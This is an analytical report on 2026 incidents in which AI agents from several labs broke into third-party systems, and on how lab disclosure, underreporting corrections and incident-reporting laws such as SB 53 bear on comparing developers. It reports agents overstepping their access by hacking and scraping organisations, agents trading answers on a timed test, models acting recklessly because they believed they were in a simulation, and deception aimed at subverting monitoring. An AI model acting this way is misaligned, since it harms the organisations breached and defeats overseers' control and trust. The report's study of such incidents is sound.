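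The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Anthropic was silent until late July because it didn't know about the incidents, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that silence from a clean record.

The search had also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident and the results of the wider search on September 9, about eight months after the break-in.

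Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It said the first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 incidents involving AI agents, point out that only the explanation changed, not the account of which models had acted. Readers can trust an early disclosure's account of what happened more than its explanation of why.

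### What outsiders found first

Much of what we know about OpenAI's agents came from outside the company. In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than ten newly discovered sites, citing six independent investigations, and noted that this activity did not amount to hacking.

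A more serious case became public on September 23, when the Australian government announced that OpenAI's agents had broken into an agency holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and had seen non-public information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the break-in happened in June and that, according to the government, OpenAI did not disclose it to Australia until September 10.

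On the same day, the research organisation Transluce released a dataset that moved the earliest reported AI agent activity back from May to March. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats and found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents looking up data. The activity goes back to at least March 6, with weaker evidence from November 2025, and continues until at least September 16.

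Three times in May and June, agents that couldn't get data by normal means tried to hack the organisation that held it. The targets were a university's digital library, a public data site and an Australian health statistics agency. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any attempt succeeded. They link the last two attempts to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, methods and timing match.

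The dataset is especially valuable because no developer decided what went into it. But it covers only requests that left a public trace, and the link between OpenAI and the March activity is circumstantial. The agents may also have started before March, the earliest known date.

More findings followed within days. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed hacking attempts and found no case in which agents had reached non-public information. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reported that a digital forensics company had traced the agents to 55 sites between March and September, and that most of what they collected there was public.

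Nolan suggests that OpenAI may have hidden these events or may not have known about them. Ignorance probably explains much of the silence. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI as saying that it has "petabytes" of agents' activity logs to review, which will take months, and note that it has been notifying dozens of third parties. To judge the delay, we would still need to know when OpenAI learned of the Australian break-in.

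The public certainly hasn't seen everything. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. That total includes failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most episodes are not known to have done any harm, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's four break-ins.

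### Google, Meta and the labs that said nothing

Irregular had also tested other companies' models. It says that in late July it told the relevant developers their models had breached real systems during its tests. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on July 27, so Anthropic's search may well have prompted those notices.

Meta acknowledged an incident to the BBC in early August, according to TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google did not confirm until mid-September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Bloomberg reported this on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's notices.

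On August 6, the programmer Simon Willison joked in a post that Gemini needed to catch up on "the accidentally cyberattacking other companies thing". Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* quoted the post. According to Irregular, Google already knew about the break-ins when Willison posted this.

| Developer | Known search of its own records | What it has said |
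|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with months of work left in September | Several incidents, some of which outsiders found first |
| Anthropic | Yes, about 481 million transcripts | Four incidents and no others as severe |
| Meta | None announced | An incident in Irregular's tests |
| Google | None announced | Three break-ins in Irregular's tests |
| xAI and Chinese labs | None announced | Apparently nothing |

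None of these labs has said that it searched and found nothing at all. Such a statement would be evidence, but its strength would depend on the quality of the search. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known. Suppose we think there is a 40% chance that a lab had an incident, and that its search would catch one 75% of the time. A clean result should then lower our estimate to about 14%. If a lab doesn't say whether it has searched, we can't make this adjustment.

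How a company discloses can matter as well as when. Lemieux and Abouzeid left incidents known only through the press out of their inventory. It includes all four break-ins by Anthropic's models but none by Meta's or Google's, probably because those two companies confirmed theirs to journalists. Anyone who uses the inventory to count break-ins by developer will get zero for Meta and Google.

### When silence signals bad news

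In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how a company's silence can reveal what it is hiding. In their models, the company can prove what it knows at no cost, and everyone is aware that it has this information. The company can withhold the information but can't lie about it.

Suppose each lab has had between zero and ten incidents, with every number equally likely. If outsiders assume that a silent lab has had the average of five, every lab with fewer than five gains by publishing its count. The labs that are still silent then average 7.5, so those with five, six or seven publish too. The average among the rest rises to nine, so labs with eight gain by publishing, and then labs with nine do too. Only labs with ten incidents have nothing to gain, so outsiders can assume that any lab that stays silent has had ten.

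Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that everyone knows the company is informed. Some companies have no information and can't prove that they have none, so outsiders can't distinguish them from companies withholding bad news. Suppose that half the labs in the example have never searched their logs. These labs average five incidents and have nothing to publish, which lowers the average for silent labs. Labs that know of five or fewer incidents still publish, but those that know of six or more do better by staying quiet. Outsiders should then expect a silent lab to have had about 5.9 incidents, slightly more than the overall average of five.

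Google's silence in August fits Dye's model, because Google knew about the break-ins but the public had no way to tell that it did. If Irregular had announced in July which developers it was contacting, people would have drawn conclusions from Google's silence within days.

The labs' situation differs from both models in some ways. Disclosure carries risks such as lawsuits, and in the first example, a lab with nine incidents only lowers outsiders' estimate from 9.5 to nine by disclosing, which would hardly justify those risks. Outsiders also can't easily check a lab's count, so a lab could admit to three incidents and leave out a fourth. And Dye assumes that companies don't choose to be ignorant, whereas a lab can choose not to search for incidents. If outsiders can't tell whether a lab has looked, a lab that expects bad news has a reason not to look.

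### How far silence should move us

A short calculation shows how much the meaning of a lab's silence depends on whether the lab has looked for incidents. Suppose again, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance that a lab had a serious incident, and that any search would find it. Suppose also that a lab that finds an incident discloses it 30% of the time, and that a lab that finds nothing announces this 80% of the time.

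If there is a 90% chance that the lab searched, a lab with an incident stays silent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. For a lab without one, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a silent lab had an incident:

(0.4 × 0.73) / (0.4 × 0.73 + 0.6 × 0.28) ≈ 63%

| Chance that the lab searched | Chance that it would announce a clean search | Chance of an incident, given silence |
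|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 33% |

A lab's silence suggests incidents only if a lab with a clean record would probably have said so. If labs never announce that they searched for incidents and found none, silence is mildly reassuring, because some labs with incidents would have disclosed them.

Before July 2026, labs had little reason to announce that they had searched for break-ins and found none. That changed when Anthropic published its results and urged other labs to do similar reviews. A large lab that has said nothing months later deserves a little more suspicion than before. The third row probably fits xAI and the Chinese labs best, since we don't know whether they have searched or even run tests like these. Their silence should lower our opinion of them only slightly, if at all.

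### Why companies disclose or withhold

A developer's clearest reason to keep quiet is legal. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that if a company writes down how its AI caused harm, people who sue it may obtain the document through discovery. The risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

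OpenAI's disclosure soon drew legal scrutiny. On August 4, two weeks later, a group of state Attorneys General (2026) wrote that, on the facts already public, the company may have violated state and federal law, and asked it to preserve its records. Saying nothing might have carried little legal risk in California. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face case did not meet the reporting threshold of its AI safety law.

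McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would leave outsiders with even less information. More broadly, McGregor hopes for blameless reporting as in aviation, where people report failures because they trust that the purpose is to prevent the next one.

Developers have good reason to leave out technical details that could help other attackers or expose the victims, but security is a poor reason to disclose nothing at all. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved, but still published an account six days after finding the first three incidents.

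Disclosure can also earn trust. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration but wanted it to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The best argument for disclosure is that other labs learn from it. OpenAI's post led Anthropic to search its records, and Anthropic found break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. If OpenAI had kept quiet, some of those victims might still not know. Most of that benefit went to other organisations, while OpenAI bore the legal and reputational consequences. Companies will therefore tend to disclose less than would be best for everyone.

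### Does counting disclosed incidents punish candour?

A mid-August ranking of developers by the break-ins they had disclosed from Irregular's tests would have counted none for Google and three for Anthropic. A month later Google had also disclosed three, although Gemini's behaviour in May had not changed. Such a ranking would have rewarded Google for waiting and penalised Anthropic for its openness in September, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing to give METR access to its transcripts.

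The complaint is fair, but it applies to only part of OpenAI's record. Outsiders found the wiki and the March activity, so counting those against OpenAI doesn't punish it for being candid.

Disclosing an incident doesn't excuse it either. Hugging Face's systems were just as compromised after OpenAI admitted responsibility, and a disclosed break-in is still evidence that a lab failed to contain its models. Ignoring every incident that a company reported itself would discard some of the best evidence we have. It makes more sense to judge the incident and the disclosure separately. OpenAI can deserve credit for naming itself within a day and blame for not acting on the warnings in May.

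The credit has to be large enough to affect what companies do. Suppose an incident costs a company R in fines, lost customers and bad press if it discloses the incident, and H if someone else exposes it. If hidden incidents are exposed with probability p, a company that cares only about these costs will disclose when R is less than p × H. H must therefore be more than four times R if outsiders expose a quarter of hidden incidents, but only more than twice R if they expose half. By raising p, independent investigations like Transluce's give companies more reason to disclose, even when they find nothing new about a particular company.

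## How much goes unreported, and can it be corrected for?

To compare two developers fairly, an outsider needs to know how much more likely one is to report an incident than the other. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI labs. Medical researchers have measured differences in reporting for drug side effects and surgical complications, and their results give some idea of how large the gaps can be.

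### What medicine has measured

Many countries collect voluntary reports of suspected drug side effects. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had checked how complete these reports were. Researchers in each study searched intensively for side effects and then worked out how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

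For comparing organisations, the spread across studies matters more than the median. In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported, so a hundred reports could mean anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 side effects. Some of that spread comes from differences in the studies' methods, but it is still a good reason not to assume that two organisations miss the same share.

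Researchers have also measured surveillance bias in hospitals. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) used insurance claims for 954,926 hospital stays for major operations to study blood clots after surgery, a complication that US hospitals are judged on. The quarter of hospitals with the lowest scanning rates did 32 scans for clots per 1,000 patients and found 5.0 clots. The quarter with the highest rates did 167 scans per 1,000 and found 13.5 clots, after adjustment for differences in patients' risk.

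The link alone doesn't prove that extra scanning raised the count, because a hospital whose patients get more clots will also order more scans. But the hospitals that scanned most found roughly one clot per 12 scans, compared with one per six at those that scanned least. That suggests they were also scanning patients with weaker symptoms and finding clots that other hospitals would have missed. Hospitals that ranked highest on size, accreditations and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those that ranked lowest (95.5% against 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8).

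Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the analysis with better patient data from clinical records and a more detailed adjustment for risk, and scanning was still the main factor behind a hospital's clot rate. Adjusting for risk removes differences between patients but not differences in how thoroughly hospitals look for clots. Similarly, adjusting an AI developer's incidents for the kinds of people who use its product would not correct for how closely the developer monitors them.

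### Warnings from aviation and software security

Since 1976, US pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it. The FAA offers some protection from penalties to people who report within ten days.

Both agencies warn against treating the number of reports as a rate. NASA explains in the notice accompanying its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) that it gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which could be over half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near collisions may seem more common in one area only because pilots there know about the reporting system and are more willing to use it. The FAA adds that the reports generally shouldn't be used to determine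 trends. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database.

NASA says that a count of reports gives a minimum for the true number of events. That holds only if the events were what the reporters thought they were, but nobody investigates most reports. The 50 drone reports that NASA released in January 2026 include one from a pilot who hit either a drone or a bird, and one from a pilot who nearly hit a drone or a kite. Many others come from drone operators who admit to flying without permission. They have a reason to report, since doing so may protect them from a penalty.

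NASA also removes the names of people and companies from the reports, which encourages honesty but makes it impossible to use them to compare airlines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, set up a similar voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents. Developers could learn a lot from it, but outsiders couldn't use it to rank them because the reports would be anonymous.

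Software security has a longer history of misleading rankings. Steve Christey and Brian Martin, who each helped maintain a large public database of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), complain in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) that people misuse such databases to decide which of two competing products is more secure. The number of recorded flaws depends on which products researchers choose to examine and what they decide to publish. In 2008, a single researcher using simple methods caused a large spike in reports of one type of flaw. From 2012, two researchers caused a similar spike for a single product. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping his findings private to give his new business an advantage, which would lower the count without making any system safer.

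The databases add distortions of their own. One database may list ten related flaws as a single entry while another lists them as ten, which Christey and Martin call abstraction bias. Scorers also tend to give vague reports the worst possible severity score because they can't rule out the worst case. A company whose flaws are poorly described could therefore seem to have more dangerous ones. The AI Incident Database has similar problems, since one editor supplied most of its recent growth and its editors must decide when to split an incident.

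### Estimating what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents are missing from both of two lists by checking how much the lists overlap. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database then contains 60 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 500:

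total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two databases together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 of the estimated 500 are in neither. The 95% range for the total is roughly 420 to 580. If the lists were a tenth as long, with 20 and 15 incidents and six in common, the estimate would be 50 and the range about 30 to 75. A range that wide is of little use for ranking developers, most of whom have few incidents on record.

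The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same kinds of incident in the same period and that every entry describes a real incident. The analyst must also be able to tell when two entries describe the same event. An incident on the first list must be no more likely than any other incident to be on the second.

Databases that rely on the press break this last assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor share many of their sources. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and journalists covered 500 of them. If one database picks up 40% of the covered incidents and the other independently picks up 30%, they will list 200 and 150, with 60 in common. The formula again gives 500, the number journalists covered, and it would still give 500 if 10,000 incidents had happened and journalists had covered the same number.

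The estimate of 500 may be too low even for the incidents that journalists covered. The biggest stories are likely to be in both databases, which increases the overlap and so reduces the estimate.

Mistakes in matching entries can instead make the estimate too high. If an analyst overlooked 15 of the 60 matches, the estimated total would rise from 500 to 667. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases, they first grouped records that had similar wording and were dated within 45 days of each other, then had a language model decide which described the same incident. They told the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. This rule made sense for their purpose, but it would inflate a capture-recapture estimate.

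No published study appears to apply capture-recapture to AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but don't use the method, and their figures suggest that it wouldn't help much with chatbots. For 2025, they found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots in the AI Incident Database and three broadly similar cases in the OECD's monitor. If the two lists had only one case in common, the formula would give a total of 18. They also estimate that there were 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm that year. Most such conversations presumably don't end in injury, so the two figures measure different things, but we can still learn very little about harm on that scale from lists this short.

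Some entries can't be matched with individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues found one in the AI Incident Database that is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a single entry represents a great many people.

### How different would reporting have to be?

An analyst who can't measure reporting probabilities can still work out how different they would have to be to change a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, and it starts from the following relationship:

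true rate of B / true rate of A = (reported rate of B / reported rate of A) × (reporting probability of A / reporting probability of B)

In the earlier invented example, developer A had 0.8 reports per million uses and developer B had 0.6, so B's reported rate was 0.75 times A's.

| B's reporting probability, as a share of A's | B's true rate, as a share of A's |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
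| 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 3 |

B's true incident rate is higher than A's if B's reporting probability is less than 0.75 times A's. A gap that size is plausible, since the hospitals that looked hardest in the clot study recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those that looked least. If AI developers differed as much in the share of incidents they detect, we couldn't trust a ranking unless one reported rate was more than 2.7 times the other.

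The analyst can also turn this into a probability. Mengesha and colleagues handle an uncertain estimate by choosing a factor, such as two, and assuming a 95% chance that the true value lies between half the estimate and double it. We can treat the ratio of A's and B's reporting probabilities the same way, with equal reporting as the best guess. If the factor is 1.5, there is about an 8% chance that B is truly worse than A. The chance rises to 30% with a factor of three and 40% with a factor of ten. These figures depend entirely on the factor, which is a guess, but stating it lets readers replace it with their own.

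Sometimes the analysis shows that underreporting matters little. In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Even if the human record were complete, Waymo's true rate would match the human rate only if more than two-thirds of its crashes that were serious enough to count were missing from the federal data.

The comparison between Tesla and Waymo is similar. Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 reported crashes of any kind per million miles, and Waymo's had 7.4. Underreporting could explain Tesla's higher rate only if Tesla reported more than 1.6 times as large a share of its crashes as Waymo. That is impossible if Waymo reports at least 62% of its crashes, because Tesla can't report more than 100%. Underreporting is a less serious problem for this comparison than the doubts about Tesla's mileage, the small number of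 crashes and the different rules behind the two counts.

The same approach works for trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated that incidents per unit of AI use fell by 80%. Underreporting could explain the whole fall only if the share of incidents that become public had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level, which seems unlikely in only two years.

### Counting only the most serious harms

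If companies can easily miss or conceal minor incidents, an analyst could compare only incidents too serious to hide, a method called severity restriction. It requires companies to report about the same share of their serious incidents, though not necessarily all of them.

Evidence from medicine is mixed on whether serious harms get reported. In the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir compared, a median of 95% of all side effects went unreported, as did a median of 80% of the more serious ones. In the hospital studies of serious side effects, the median was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of the 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian hospital, by contrast,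 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file.

The Canadian patients were gravely ill, so they were noticed, but their cases were missing because nobody reported them. Before anyone can report an AI incident, somebody also has to recognise that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into an incident database as a series of filters, in which recognising the harm as an AI failure comes right after detecting it. A fatal robotaxi crash passes this filter easily, because the car is at the scene. A death by suicide will be recorded, but a chatbot's role in it may come out only if a relative reads the conversations. Serious harms therefore suit this method only if the AI's involvement is hard to overlook.

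The other drawback of counting only serious incidents is that there are few of them. In the invented example, A truly had 100 incidents and B had 60. Suppose that one in 20 was so serious that it was bound to become public. A would have five serious incidents over 100 million uses and B would have three over 20 million, so B's rate would correctly be three times A's. But if the two products were equally safe, B would still have at least three of the eight about 13% of the time. Counting only serious incidents would remove the reporting bias but leave too little data to be confident in the result.

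Comparing only serious crashes also changes the question. A robotaxi could have fewer fatal crashes than its rivals but more minor ones, which this comparison would miss. Air bag deployments are a useful compromise for cars because they are much more common than deaths and don't depend on anyone's opinion of how bad the damage was.

### Checking reports against independent records

The most direct way to correct for underreporting is to measure it. An auditor collects incidents from a source the developer doesn't control, such as police reports, and checks what share of them the developer also reported. That share estimates the probability that the developer reports an incident.

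The audit can be small. Suppose an auditor independently finds 25 incidents for each of our two developers, and that A had reported 20 of them and B five. The 95% range for A's reporting probability is 59% to 93%, and for B's it is 7% to 41%. Even if A's probability were 59% and B's were 41%, B's would be 0.69 times A's. That is below the break-even point of 0.75, so the auditor could conclude that B was more dangerous than A, despite its lower reported rate.

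The result depends on the quality of the independent source. Police mostly hear about more serious crashes, which a company is also more likely to report, so an audit based on police records would probably overstate how many of its minor crashes the company reports. The company's reports must also not depend on the source. If a company files a report only because the police contacted it, comparing its reports with police records will make the company seem better at detecting crashes than it is.

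Comparing totals isn't enough either. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) covers 20 types of drug reaction in the UK from 1996 to 2000. The number of voluntary reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital admissions, and from 7% to 168% for fatal reactions. Where the figure is above 100%, the hospital records must have missed some cases or classified them differently. An auditor can avoid this problem by matching individual cases, which also reveals which kinds of incident go missing.

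Another option is to monitor a sample of users closely. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, calculated the rate of side effects per 10,000 daily doses of two eye medicines, both from voluntary reports and from a study that actively looked for side effects. The researchers worked for a drug company. The ratio of the two rates measures underreporting without matching individual cases. An AI lab could similarly have people carefully review a random sample of conversations, then compare the rate of harm they find with the rate in its incident reports.

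Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents from independent databases to US securities filings, much as an audit would. Companies had reported under 2% of the incidents themselves. This doesn't show that they broke any rules, because they only have to disclose what matters to investors. The figure also can't be applied to every developer, because the study left out companies whose shares aren't publicly traded. One of these, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet.

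Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the filings had at least mentioned the type of risk involved. The filings had mentioned it for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or was attacked, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society more broadly, for example through disinformation. If other kinds of disclosure also vary this much by type of harm, an auditor who measures a company's reporting probability for one type shouldn't apply it to another.

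### What is feasible today

| Correction | Road vehicles | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Possible for robotaxis, using company and police reports | Not with the existing databases |
| Sensitivity analysis | Possible, often with a narrow range of assumptions | Possible, but the range is very wide |
| Severity restriction | Works for injuries and air bag deployments, but deaths are too rare | Seldom works, because the AI's role is easy to miss |
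| Audit | Possible with police, hospital or insurance records | Mostly depends on the lab's cooperation |

Robotaxis are the easiest case because their crashes happen in public and other people record them. Insurance claims would be especially useful for an audit, since they include minor crashes that never reach the police. Capture-recapture is less reliable here than an audit, because serious crashes are likely to appear in both the company's reports and the police's. An analyst could reduce that problem by estimating each severity level separately. NHTSA already makes some checks of this kind but doesn't publish an estimate of how many crashes each company misses.

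Level 2 driver assistance is harder to audit because the police may record a crash without knowing whether the system was on. An auditor would still need data from the car.

For AI labs, the best records of what went wrong are the labs' own logs. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts in effect audited its smaller search in July, which had found three of the four break-ins now known. But Anthropic carried out both searches, and four incidents are far too few for a precise estimate of how much a search misses. Outsiders could audit OpenAI's agents to some extent, because the agents left traces on other organisations' systems. If OpenAI published a full list of the sites its agents had attacked, researchers could check how many of the attacked sites they had found independently were on it. They can't do this for chatbot conversations, which usually leave no public trace.

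Insurers may eventually hold a second set of incident records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests they could require a detailed technical report before paying a major claim involving an AI agent, which would give businesses a financial reason to provide one. But most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under general policies that neither include nor exclude it explicitly, so insurers can't easily tell how much they are covering.

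## Will the new incident-reporting laws make developers comparable?

The new incident-reporting laws should help regulators, but they won't let outsiders compare one AI developer with another. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to tell a regulator about serious incidents. The public will see few of these reports, and outsiders can check a developer's reports only if the developer cooperates. None of the laws makes developers routinely report how much people use their models.

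### Who has to report, and to whom

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of such models with revenue over $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
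| What counts | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Nearly the same as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
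| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Routine usage data | No | No | No |

New York's law was originally broader. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered cases where a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's.

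Illinois followed in mid-2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The main difference is that Illinois also requires independent audits of large developers. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could check whether the developer had reported everything it should have, and California doesn't require anyone to check this.

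The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the AI Act leaves vague. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign. It must still report serious incidents under the Act, but not on the code's timetable, so deadlines can differ between developers even within the EU.

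The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supports the states' general approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to collect reports, but it doesn't establish what they should contain.

### What California counts as an incident

Two of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft. The second is a developer losing control of a model. A thief could copy a model's weights and use them for years without the theft becoming reportable under the first definition,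 if nobody was killed or injured as a result.

The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that materializes. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The natural reading is that the harm must reach that scale, although the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

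Deception is the only ground for reporting that doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, since developers would otherwise have to report tests that worked as intended.

Injuries and deaths are fairly objective triggers for reporting, although people may disagree about whether the model caused them. Deception is a less objective trigger because someone has to judge whether it materially increased a catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

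*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened the requirement to report hacking. The act's whistleblower section still uses a broader definition, which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. An employee could therefore be legally protected for raising concerns about an incident that the company does not have to report.

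### Deadlines and secrecy

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Since both deadlines run from discovery, a lab that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report them. Large developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard of monitoring.

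The duty to report covers every developer above the computing threshold, but the section on penalties covers only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that failed to report would break the law without risking a fine under that section. For large developers, the final amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

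The state's reporting form must include fields for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports too. The act exempts all of these reports from public records requests because, according to the legislature, publishing them could endanger the public or hamper efforts to deal with an incident.

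### What can an anonymised summary say about one developer?

From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety.

A total of zero would be the most informative result, because readers would know that the office had reviewed no critical incident from any developer, though some could still have happened. With a total of three, readers would know only that no developer accounted for more than three. If one of the incidents had already been in the news, they might guess which developer was involved, but they would learn little new.

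The summary could still put pressure on developers to say whether they were involved. Suppose five developers are covered and the state announces one incident. If the four that weren't involved each said so, the fifth's silence would suggest that the incident was its own. A false denial could violate SB 53, which forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. But the law doesn't require developers to comment, and one might refuse on principle so that its silence after a later incident wouldn't suggest involvement.

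Developers may also drop out of the state's totals. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with those instead, even if the federal rules don't require reports to California. If one developer did so and its rivals didn't, the state's total could fall without any change in safety. KPMG warns that the federal government may also challenge or override some state AI laws.

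### The first test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho in the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Snow had good reason to rule out most of the definition, since there were no known deaths or injuries and nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion.

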